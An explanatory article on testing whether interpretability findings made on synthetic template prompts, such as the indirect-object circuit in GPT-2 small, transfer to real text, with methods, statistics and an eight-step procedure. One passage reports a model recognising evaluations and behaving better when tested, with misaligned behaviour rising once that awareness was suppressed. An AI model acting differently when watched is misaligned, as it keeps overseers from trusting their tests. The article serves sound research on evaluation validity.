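# Expected transfer tests in interpretability: checking on real data what was found on synthetic inputs

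## Synthetic inputs, real data and what a transfer test is

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. Training a language model adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

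Researchers often base interpretability claims on experiments with a narrow range of inputs made for the purpose, such as sentences built from a fixed template, dialogues generated by another model, or images optimised to activate one neuron. In an expected transfer test, they state what such a claim predicts for data that was not made for the experiment, then measure whether the prediction holds.

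### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. Most interpretability methods either read the activations or change them.

Ablation is the crudest way of changing a model's activations. The researcher removes one component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, and observes the effect on the output. Activation patching uses a more informative replacement, an activation the model produced on another prompt. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the capital of France and the same prompt about Italy. If copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that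 activation carries part of what distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot identify what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Experiments of this kind, repeated over many components, can pick out a circuit: a subset of the network's components and connections that, on the researchers' account, carries out a given task. The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is gone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, write it as

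f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a score on the task, N the full network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. At f = 1 the circuit alone matches the whole network on that score; at f = 0 it does no better than the fully ablated one.

Researchers use other methods to look for concepts in a model's activations. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to detect a property chosen in advance, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does, such as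 making it refuse.

These methods support claims of different strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A probe that predicts refusal well from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that changing those activations changes refusal under the conditions of the test, but the same change might not work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication with interventions. After an ablation, later components can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies from input to input.

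### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses several of these methods together to study how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the verb.

The researchers built their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places and objects. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and filled the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words, all one token long. Each template also had a version with the first two names swapped. They scored the model by its logit difference, here its raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher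 than the other 99.3% of the time.

Then they worked backwards from the output. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. For each head, the researchers replaced its direct signal to the output with the signal from a matching sentence about three unrelated people. Three heads in the late layers contributed most to the right answer. These "name mover" heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. The researchers then applied the same procedure to whatever influences the name movers. They found four heads that turn the name movers away from John, and from there traced back to heads that respond to John's name occurring twice. Together the heads find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The complete circuit has 26 heads in 7 classes.

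With the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. The model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and which the study did not try to explain, stayed in place. Wang and colleagues also report limits to their account. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found some that separated their logit differences by as much as 3.09, close to the full model's original score.

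The "wild" in the title refers to the model, GPT-2 small, which learned this behaviour during its ordinary training. The sentences used in the experiment were synthetic.

### What a template buys, and what it costs

A template gives the experimenter pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" makes John the right answer, and any difference between the two runs must come from that word. Wang and colleagues used a variant with three unrelated names because it keeps the grammar and removes the answer. Since the template's wording is fixed and every name is one token long, a given position has the same role in every sentence made from the template. This let the researchers average a head's activation over many sentences and use the average as their neutral value for ablation.

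The template determines the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task in the same model, gives ease of scoring and prompts that vary along controlled dimensions as reasons for choosing the task. Templates can also generate many examples. A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs, so 15 templates in two word orders produce 297,000 sentences even if the place and object stay the same. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 instances for their benchmark and kept back a private test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. Ordinary text offers few of these advantages. A sentence from a news site doesn't come with a matching sentence that differs by one word, and it may have several equally good continuations.

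The drawback is that the finding depends on the template. GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task varies with the prompts and the scoring. The original study's 99.3% is the share of prompts on which the model ranked the correct name above the other name. The model scored 92% in Mueller and colleagues' version, where it had to generate the answer itself, and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. Mueller and colleagues point out that the comparison prompt matters too. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies the model's preference for the indirect object over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object. The circuit can also depend on the template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, templates for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups whose circuits hardly overlap.

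### What "synthetic" and "real" cover

The study of indirect object identification used a real model and synthetic inputs. Templates are one way to make such inputs. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, to check that certain heads also attend to the previous token outside the templates. Text that a language model writes on request is synthetic too, as are images produced by feature synthesis, which adjusts an image until it activates a chosen component as strongly as possible.

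Researchers also use the word "synthetic" when the network itself is artificial. A toy model is a small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can analyse it fully. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform. Researchers also train a known quirk into an ordinary model to test whether a detection method finds it. Many call the result a model organism, though Sharkey and colleagues use that term for any network that the field studies in depth, including GPT-2. Both kinds of network are still artificial when given real text, so researchers need to check whether other networks work the same way.

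Real data means inputs that were not made for the experiment, and it varies widely. Web text is plentiful and similar to the data used in the first stage of training language models. User conversations contain instructions, follow-up questions and typing errors, and users phrase requests in more ways than an experimenter does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues on these grounds that a proposed mechanism should also explain behaviour under "naturalistic conditions". Logs of deployed agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, are full of code, tool output and error messages. A finding can hold on one of these kinds of data and fail on another, so the claim that it works on real data is incomplete unless the data is specified. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which sparse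 autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat-formatted data had one.

Some datasets are harder to classify as synthetic or real. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention heads on a corpus of ten English stories, and Mueller and colleagues include grade-school science questions among their tasks. Neither set was written to test a circuit, but neither closely resembles what people type to a chatbot. When a paper reports success on "naturalistic sentences", it helps to know who wrote them and why.

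### The expected transfer test

An expected transfer test consists of a finding with a stated scope, a prediction about real data that follows from the finding, and a measurement that could contradict the prediction. The test is called "expected" because the researcher writes the prediction down before looking at the result.

For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the claim with its scope stated is roughly that 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference on sentences from 15 templates, with averages over sentences about three unrelated people as the neutral value. A researcher who believes that the model generally identifies indirect objects this way should expect the circuit to work on web text too. She could collect passages from web pages that mention two people, mention one of them again as the giver of something, and continue with the other's name. With every head outside the circuit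 ablated, the model should still prefer the right name by most of its usual margin, and the name movers should attend to that name. She also has to say beforehand how large a shortfall would count against the claim, because otherwise almost any result can pass for partial success. Before she can measure anything, she needs a substitute for the original neutral values, because they were averages over sentences of the same template and web text has no templates.

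If she had claimed only that GPT-2 small solves these 15 templates in this way, results on web text could not disprove her claim, so there would be nothing for a transfer test to check.

"Expected transfer test" is a description, not a standard name, and the literature has no agreed definition of it. Researchers mostly discuss the practice as external validity (the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of its experiment), generalisation, or out-of-distribution testing. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that its circuit "generalizes" to other synthetic templates and to naturalistic sentences, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution data for checking probes. Joshi and colleagues borrow "transportability" from causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "transfer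 test" as a plain description in its "Cross-Band Transfer Test", which concerns bands of word frequency. "Generalisation" needs the most care of these terms because Trott uses it mainly for whether a mechanism in one model turns up in others, and a circuit could pass that check and still fail on ordinary text. The abbreviation ETT can also confuse readers, since in causal inference it stands for an unrelated quantity, the effect of treatment on the treated (the average effect of a treatment among those who received it).

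One of Wang and colleagues' further checks comes close to meeting the definition of a transfer test. They reasoned that if the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should disrupt it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the original prompts. An extra mention of John, the control, gave 0.4%. The prediction came from the circuit and could have failed, but the inputs were again templates. They used web text only for a qualitative look at one head's attention patterns on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, where the head attended to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. They did not measure the 87% figure on that text.

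## Why a result on synthetic inputs is weak evidence about real ones

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small keeps 87% of the model's performance on the templates, but this is weak evidence that it would keep about as much on web text, even with the same model and task. Several different mechanisms could produce the same results on the templates and different results elsewhere.

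### Explanations that agree on the templates

A model could use several methods to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It could work out who receives the drink, pick the name that has occurred only once, or pick the name that was not mentioned last. All three produce Mary here and the right name on every other sentence from the templates, because the giver's name always occurs twice and comes last.

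The three rules give different results on "John waited until Mary arrived, and then he gave a drink to". Working out who receives the drink still gives Mary. Looking for a name that appears only once gives no answer, because both names do, and avoiding the most recently mentioned name gives John. Ordinary writing often uses pronouns this way, but the templates always repeat the giver's name, so all three rules give the same answer on them.

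The circuit includes heads that respond to the repetition of John's name, which is evidence for the rule about names that occur once. If GPT-2 small answers "Mary" to the sentence with the pronoun, it must therefore be doing something other than detecting a repeated name, and the circuit would be only part of how it identifies indirect objects.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, researchers cannot test whether a model tracks sentiment separately from topic if the two always change together in their texts. Ablation and patching rule out some hypotheses in the class, but only for the prompts tested.

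Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. One common pattern was stating a finding from a single distribution of inputs as if it held more widely. The count depends on how the annotators read verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

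### What statistics can guarantee

A standard result in probability theory limits how far an average score can move between two kinds of input. Let s(x) be a score between 0 and 1 for an input x, such as 1 if the circuit alone picks the right name and 0 if it does not. Let P be the distribution of template sentences and Q the distribution of real passages. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs A:

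TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The two average scores cannot differ by more than this distance:

|average of s under P − average of s under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For each threshold, the probabilities that P and Q assign to the set of inputs scoring above it differ by at most TV(P, Q), so the average scores under P and Q also differ by at most TV(P, Q).

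This guarantee is practically useless for templates. Let A be the set of all sentences that the templates can produce, so that P(A) = 1, and suppose that one real passage in a million is in A. The distance is then at least 0.999999, while two averages between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Even if the circuit succeeded on every possible template sentence, its average on real passages could lie anywhere from 0.000001 to 1.

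If a researcher narrows Q to passages in which one named person gives something to another, a larger share of the sentences will resemble the templates, but 15 fixed wordings still cover very few of the ways people write about giving. The bound does not apply to scores with no fixed range, such as the logit difference.

Other bounds are tighter, but they require the score to change little between similar inputs. The circuit study gives a reason to doubt that it does, since adding one short sentence about Mary made the model choose the wrong name far more often. Whether a score changes gradually depends on how the mechanism works. Expecting the 87% to carry over therefore means assuming that whatever produces the result on the templates also operates on real text and does the same thing there, which can't be confirmed using the templates alone.

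### How the assumption fails

Synthetic inputs may contain a cue that real data lacks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception that doesn't include them. The repeated name in the indirect object templates may be a similar cue, because it identifies the giver so reliably that a mechanism can work from it alone.

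The assumption can also fail because components can have more than one function. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition, so one head or direction can take part in several computations. On sentences about two people in a shop, most of the other computations stay inactive, and the component appears to have only one function. The name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, might also copy variable names in code or cities in travel writing. The label "name mover" would then be accurate on the templates but too narrow for the model as a whole, and removing such a head would disrupt much more than the prediction of indirect objects. Conversely, a head outside the circuit that contributes nothing on the templates may be essential for longer passages with more people in them.

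Finally, synthetic inputs, most obviously random tokens and optimised images, can put the network into states that it rarely or never reaches in use. Interventions can do the same with ordinary inputs. If a researcher replaces activations on a web page with averages from template sentences, later layers receive a combination that neither kind of text produces. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that steering vectors may change the output through a shortcut that the model's own computation does not use.

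*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which a model's behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at detecting tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original 0% therefore depended on the model recognising the inputs as tests, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The 8% doesn't give the rate in ordinary use either, because it comes from an altered model in constructed scenarios.

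### How much each result should change a belief

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 50% to the claim that her finding holds on real data. If the claim is true, the finding will very likely succeed on synthetic inputs too, say with probability 95%. If the claim is false, success is still likely, say 70%, because she chose the components by how they behaved on such inputs. After a success, the probability of the claim is

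0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

Next she tests the finding on real data. She thinks it has an 85% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The table gives the results of this calculation and some variations. The numbers are all illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the synthetic and real-data results are independent given whether the claim is true.

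| Result | Probability of the claim before | Chance of this result if the claim is true | Chance of this result if it is false | Probability of the claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on synthetic inputs | 50% | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Failure on synthetic inputs | 50% | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Synthetic success, then a pass on real data | 58% | 85% | 15% | 88% |
| Synthetic success, then a failure on real data | 58% | 15% | 85% | 19% |
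| Synthetic success, then a pass on a lenient real-data test | 58% | 85% | 60% | 66% |

The strength of a result as evidence depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The synthetic success is about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true, and the pass on real data about 5.7 times. The researcher would need six more independent synthetic successes to match one pass on real data. Such successes are seldom independent, since a second template from the same person is likely to contain the same cue as the first.

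Passing a test on real data is weak evidence if a false claim would often pass too. On the lenient test, where a false claim passes 60% of the time, a pass raises the claim's probability only from 58% to 66%. Testing a vague prediction that almost any result on web text would satisfy therefore provides little more evidence than testing another synthetic template.

### The case for synthetic inputs

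The table also shows why testing on synthetic inputs is useful. A failure lowers the probability from 50% to 14%, a much larger change than a success brings. People who build the inputs know the right answer and can make the task as easy as they like. If a method cannot find a known mechanism under those conditions, there is little reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, therefore ask for evidence from controlled settings with known ground truth before anyone relies on a method in open-ended ones.

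Better synthetic experiments can also make success more informative. The 70% figure is for an experiment that most false claims would survive. If the researcher adds sentences with pronouns, extra names and repeated mentions of the receiver, each chosen because rival explanations predict different results for it, a false claim might survive only 20% of the time. Success would then raise the probability from 50% to 83%, close to the probability reached with the real-data test.

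It may be impossible to separate concepts using natural data if they always occur together. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that vary between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the natural pairs, the method cannot recover them separately. More text of the same kind would not help, so someone has to find or write pairs in which only one changes.

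### The same dispute in vision neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study vision have argued for decades about artificial and natural inputs. Much of what they know about the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, comes from showing animals bars, spots and striped patterns called gratings. In December 2005, the journal *Nature Neuroscience* published two essays on whether such artificial inputs were good enough.

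Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, called the use of natural stimuli "vital". They argued that their field's goal is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal encounters in its environment, and that this requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends traditional experiments with artificial stimuli. In one common procedure, the experimenter shows random noise, collects the images that preceded a neuron's spikes, and works out what those images have in common. This works because the points in the noise vary independently. Points in a photograph are correlated, because edges continue and surfaces have texture, so when a neuron fires, the experimenter cannot tell whether it responded to a particular feature or to something that usually accompanies that feature. Correcting for these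 correlations requires assumptions about the neuron's computation, which is what the experiment was supposed to discover.

Rust and Movshon also appealed to the history of their field. The standard model of a V1 neuron around 1985 passed the image through one or two linear filters and converted the output into a firing rate. Researchers later found five important things the model left out, including how neurons adjust to contrast and how stimuli outside a neuron's usual field of view suppress its response. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers found all five with artificial stimuli. If a complete model one day failed on natural scenes, researchers could not tell from the scenes what was missing. They would have to go back to artificial stimuli, each designed to test one hypothesis about why the model failed.

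The improved model had not been tested against V1 neurons' responses to natural stimuli because, as they acknowledged, nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual neuron. Their statement that no such response had been shown to contradict the model is therefore weaker support than it sounds.

The two camps disagreed less about testing than about discovery. Rust and Movshon wanted to use natural stimuli as the benchmark for models built with artificial ones. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review co-written by both Dan and Rust, set the standard of predicting responses to "arbitrary stimuli, including those seen in nature".

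Experiments from the same period gave reasons to insist on that benchmark. *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (David, Vinje and Gallant, 2004) compared models of V1 neurons in awake macaques fitted to responses to gratings with models fitted to responses to a stimulus with natural statistics, and found that the kind of stimulus changed the receptive field structure. *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) identified the features to which V1 neurons responded, then measured sensitivity to those features in natural and random images. Complex cells, which respond to a pattern wherever it falls within their field of view, were markedly more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells, which depend on the pattern's exact position, were not. An experimenter who used only random images would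 have identified the right features for the complex cells but underestimated how strongly the cells respond to them in ordinary vision.

Later results don't consistently favour one kind of stimulus. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) used a simple model, a linear filter followed by a nonlinear step, for cells that carry signals out of the eye. Models fitted to noise predicted responses to movies slightly worse than models fitted to movies did, but models fitted to movies failed to predict responses to noise accurately. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a much more flexible model of the mouse visual cortex, which was trained on natural video and did predict responses to noise patterns and still images. The studies differ in species, brain area and kind of model, so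 they don't settle why transfer succeeded in one and not the other.

Real data can hide errors too. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* concerns models of human vision fitted to large databases of natural images. Such a model can score well on the database and still mispredict masking, the effect by which one pattern makes another harder to see. The average score over natural images gave almost no sign of this error, but simple artificial stimuli exposed it and pointed to a correction. The corrected model remained competitive on the database.

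Researchers who study language models avoid some of the difficulties Rust and Movshon describe. They can change one word of a web page and rerun the model with everything else identical, or ablate any component while the model processes the page. So they can often test a causal claim directly on real text, which a physiologist cannot easily do with a natural scene. Correlations within the text remain a problem, as does the lack of a known right answer.

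### Current positions in interpretability

Sanchez and Yu propose grading interpretation methods on five tiers, each requiring stronger independent evidence than the last. The tiers run from basic accuracy and relevance, through expert review and stable results, to transfer and finally to predictions that new experiments confirm. The third tier already requires examples that represent the population on which people will use the method, with a documented sampling procedure. The fourth, "Scope Transferability", requires validation on at least dozens of diverse tasks and a clear statement of where the method applies.

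That fourth tier also includes tests in controlled settings with known ground truth. A method can earn partial credit for success either in a controlled setting or across real datasets, even though, by the argument above, the first is much weaker evidence than the second. All four methods that Sanchez and Yu evaluate are graded "partial" on this tier, so a reader has to check the text to learn what each one lacks. Yu helped to develop all four, so the grades are not an outside assessment.

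The top tier does not require real inputs either. One of the four methods, Generative Causal Testing, produces hypotheses about which concepts activate a brain region. A language model then writes stories designed to activate that region, and researchers measure the responses of people in a scanner. Sanchez and Yu rate the method "robust" on the top tier because the prediction comes before the experiment and the experiment can refute it. But the stories are synthetic, so a hypothesis that passes may still fail to describe what the region does when someone reads a newspaper. The framework also grades methods as a whole, so a good grade doesn't show that a particular circuit or feature found with the method will hold on real data.

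In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team recommends measuring progress by "proxy tasks", objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. When the aim is understanding, the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction that follows from the hypothesis. For example, the team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to new distributions because they were easier to interpret, but they mostly did not. The team says it learned far more from tests like this than from months of improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations.

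The essay also excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and purpose-built model organisms from what it calls "robustly useful settings", because researchers may end up studying quirks that do not generalise. This objection is about the network, not the inputs, so a study that used template prompts on a current model would avoid it but still not test whether the result transfers to real inputs.

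Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy task has the same weakness as a template. Success on the proxy matters only if it reflects structure that also operates on other inputs, and several internal explanations may fit the proxy equally well. Their example is the failure of the autoencoder classifiers, whose training data had not determined which features should generalise. The essay partly anticipates this objection by telling researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution, but leaves the choice of distribution to them.

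Trott, who studies transfer between models, distinguishes five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond: what they do, when they emerge in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, and how they are arranged in weight or activation space. He examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine differently initialised versions of each size. The heads emerged at almost the same point in every model, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied considerably. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the similar timing does not show that they play the same part in the models' predictions.

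Trott's framework mentions different prompts only in a footnote, as a further source of variation. A claim that language models in general identify indirect objects by detecting a repeated name has to hold across both models and inputs, and evidence that it holds across one is not evidence that it holds across the other.

Joshi and colleagues hope that theory can eventually replace some transfer tests. In causal inference, transportability conditions specify when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. To apply them, a researcher has to state which parts of the process stay the same between the two populations, and for a language model this is usually uncertain. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can use these conditions to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

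## How to run the test

Researchers can't yet predict from theory which findings carry over to real data, so they have to test each one separately. The test has eight steps: (1) state the finding, (2) write down a prediction, (3) choose a population of real inputs, (4) find cases in it, (5) freeze the finding, (6) edit the text to make counterfactuals, (7) measure with controls, and (8) read the failures.

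An invented example illustrates the steps. A researcher studies a language model using templates such as "Anna met Paul at the station. Later, Paul thanked", which should continue with "Anna". She finds four attention heads that attend to the earlier mention of a name and raise the model's score for it, and she calls them name-copying heads. She plans to test whether they do the same on web pages, using 400 passages from 100 documents.

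### Steps 1 and 2: the finding and the prediction

The researcher first turns her notes from the templates into a testable claim. The label "name-copying heads" is too vague, because it could mean that the heads copy only names, that they copy any repeated word, or that the model can't repeat a name without them, and these claims imply different results. She writes: "When the next word is a personal name that the text has already mentioned, these four heads attend to the earlier mention and raise the name's score, and the model's preference for that name over another person's depends on these heads." Next to the claim she records the evidence so far, which is 12 templates with two people in each.

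Then she writes down what the claim predicts for web pages. In each passage she will ablate the four heads and record how far this lowers the logit difference between the right name and another person's. She will repeat this with 20 random sets of four heads from the same layers. The finding holds in a passage if ablating the name-copying heads causes a larger fall than ablating any of the random sets. If the four heads had no special role, this would happen by chance in about one passage in 21. She predicts that the finding will hold in at least 60% of passages, and will count a result below 40% as evidence against the claim and anything in between as inconclusive.

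This step usually goes wrong because the prediction is too vague ("the heads will matter on web text") or because the researcher chooses the threshold after seeing the result. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a formal Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline to prevent this. In the first stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it before generating any test data, and tests it blind on new models. In the second, she intervenes on the network at several strengths, with controls. In the third, she keeps every setting fixed and checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions.

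Bugaud tried the pipeline on a claim about Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. The claim was about dimensions of their activity that do not vary with the input. The blind test used 300 new models. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. In the final stage, the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can reject a claim. The pipeline is for claims about populations of models, so a researcher with one model and a claim about its inputs would have to test the claim on new passages instead of new models.

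### Steps 3 and 4: finding real cases

The claim determines which real inputs can test it. The researcher's claim is about "text" in general, but she decides to test it on English web pages published after the model's training data ended, so she narrows the claim to match. A passage is usable if the next word is the name of a person the page has already mentioned, and the page has also mentioned someone else. She draws pages at random until she has 100 with at least four usable passages each, then draws four usable passages at random from each page.

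Without the limit of four, a few long match reports or short stories could supply most of the sample. The rule also excludes pages with few names, so the result won't apply to them. Passages from the same page share an author, a topic and often the same names, so 400 passages from 100 pages carry less information than 400 from separate pages. The margin of error has to allow for that.

The test would be circular if she found the passages by searching for places where the four heads attend strongly to a name, because she would be choosing passages where the heads already behave as she claims.

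*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of test text can change the result. It argues that the main job of one attention head in GPT-2 small is to lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. To test this, the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression and measured how much of the head's effect on the output remained. Across OpenWebText, 76.9% remained, compared with 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the output most. The same explanation would have looked 11 percentage points better if they had tested it only on text where the head was most influential.

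Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, avoids the problem when studying heads that continue repeated sequences. For the tests on natural text, Xu selected positions in OpenWebText where the next word had appeared earlier in the context, a criterion that depends only on the text. The researcher in the example likewise selects passages using a program that recognises personal names, then reads them to remove mistakes, such as "Paris" used for the city.

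She marks passages where the model prefers the wrong name but keeps them in the sample. In some of them, the heads may be working while other components push harder in the opposite direction, and leaving these out would hide one way the finding can fail.

Random sampling works less well for features that are rarely active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested descriptions of features on random text fragments as well as on the fragments where each feature was most active. Most of a feature's activity occurs in a few fragments, so a small random sample tends to miss them and underestimate how well the description fits. For a rarely active feature, a researcher needs a larger sample or one with more text on the relevant topic, selected by its words rather than by the feature's activity.

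### Steps 5 and 6: freezing the finding and editing the text

Before measuring anything on the 400 passages, the researcher finalizes everything she could still adjust: the four heads, the thresholds, the rules for excluding a passage and the code. If she needs to try things out on web text, she uses other pages.

The most tempting mistake is to search for the heads again with web pages included. This would spoil the test, because a search on mixed data can find a circuit that works on both kinds of input even if the original one doesn't transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give an example in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, slightly worse than ablating everything, and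 the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as well as or better than the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

Searching for heads on templates and web pages together could also return a set that works on both, even if the model uses different mechanisms for each. That set's high score would not be evidence about the original four heads.

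A frozen setting can look arbitrary when it came from a different model or dataset. To check it, a researcher can try other settings after the main test, as long as she reports the frozen result first. Xu chose a cut-off for including heads in a circuit on one model and applied it unchanged to three larger ones. A later check of other cut-offs showed that the original had captured at least 94% of the effect in each.

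She can't carry over the neutral value for ablation, because it was an average over template sentences. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a substitute that works on any text. For each text under test, the researchers replace the activations of the parts they consider unimportant with activations from one other text. She can do the same with her four heads, using the same replacement text for the random sets.

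In step 6, the researcher makes a second version of each text that differs in one respect. Templates provided such pairs automatically. Suppose a passage describes how Priya opened a bakery with her cousin Tom and stops just before another mention of Priya. The researcher replaces every "Priya" in the passage with "Laura". If the model was copying the name from the passage, it should now give "Laura" a higher probability than "Priya".

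She then runs the model three times, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes for activation patching in general. The clean run uses the original passage and the corrupt run uses the edited one. In the patched run, she copies the heads' activations from one of these runs into the other. Putting corrupt activations into the clean run tests whether the heads are necessary for the right answer, and the reverse tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

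Small edits can introduce faults that are easy to miss. If the new name has more tokens than the old one, every later position shifts and the patch lands on the wrong word. If the new name doesn't fit the pronouns, the model may react to the mismatch. If the researcher overlooks one mention, the old name is still there to copy. She checks each passage for these faults before looking at the heads, and reports how many passages she dropped from the patching experiment. The ablation test still uses all 400, since it needs only the original text.

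### Step 7: controls

The next step is to run the frozen measurement on the name-copying heads, on things that should fail it, and on at least one thing that should pass.

The most basic control is to ablate random components. Xu ablated six selected heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, and the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Ablating six random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. So more than a third of the fall could have come from removing any six heads in those layers. The random heads have to come from the same layers because layers differ in how much they affect the output. A single random set is a noisy comparison, and Xu recommends at least five sets when the control has a large effect.

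As a control, the researcher also runs the test at positions on the same pages where the next word is not a name, because the name-copying heads might be active everywhere. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traced which heads GPT-2 small uses on the indirect object task and found several that were active on almost every prompt. Subtracting what the model did on contrasting templates without the task removed those heads from the results.

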